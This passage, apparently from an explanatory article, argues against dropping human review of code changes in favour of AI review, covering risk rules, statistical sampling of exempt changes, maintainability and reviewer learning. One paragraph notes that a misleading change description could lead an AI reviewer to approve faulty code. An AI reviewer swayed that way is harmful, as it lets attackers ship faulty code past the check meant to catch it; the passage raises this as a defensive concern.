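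Yang and colleagues think that current evidence justifies merging without human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences, and that a person should make the final decision on anything important. For companies, He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review and tracking the code that people no longer read.

### The case against dropping review elsewhere

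A team has to decide how risky a change is before anyone has read it closely. A rule based on size would miss the four-line invoice page. It would be better to send every change involving customer data to a person, and teams can do this automatically by checking which files or database tables a change touches. Letting developers rate their own changes is less safe, because a developer with an output target has a reason to call a change low-risk.

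The estimate of one serious fault in 200 is also hard to check once people stop reviewing the exempt requests. The team could have people review a random tenth of them, which is 100 a year. But even if those 100 contained no serious faults, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 100, six times the estimate. The sample would reveal a very bad rule within a year, but not a moderately bad one.

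Automatic approval may also attract abuse. If a misleading description can lead an AI reviewer to approve faulty code, an attacker could write one on purpose. The risk is greater for an open-source project that accepts changes from strangers than for a company that knows its developers.

In Yang and colleagues' data, human reviewers were better than AI at catching problems that would make code harder to maintain, while AI was better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. A rule based on risk would exempt small, untidy changes from human review because each one rarely does much harm alone, but hundreds of them can make a system difficult for anyone to change safely.

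Reading routine changes teaches reviewers how a system works, as tracking down bugs by hand does. For instance, a reviewer who had read the small change that introduced accounts for subsidiaries would be more likely to ask which invoices those accounts can open. Teams that exempt routine changes from human review could therefore have people take turns reading a sample of them, even if they rarely find a fault.
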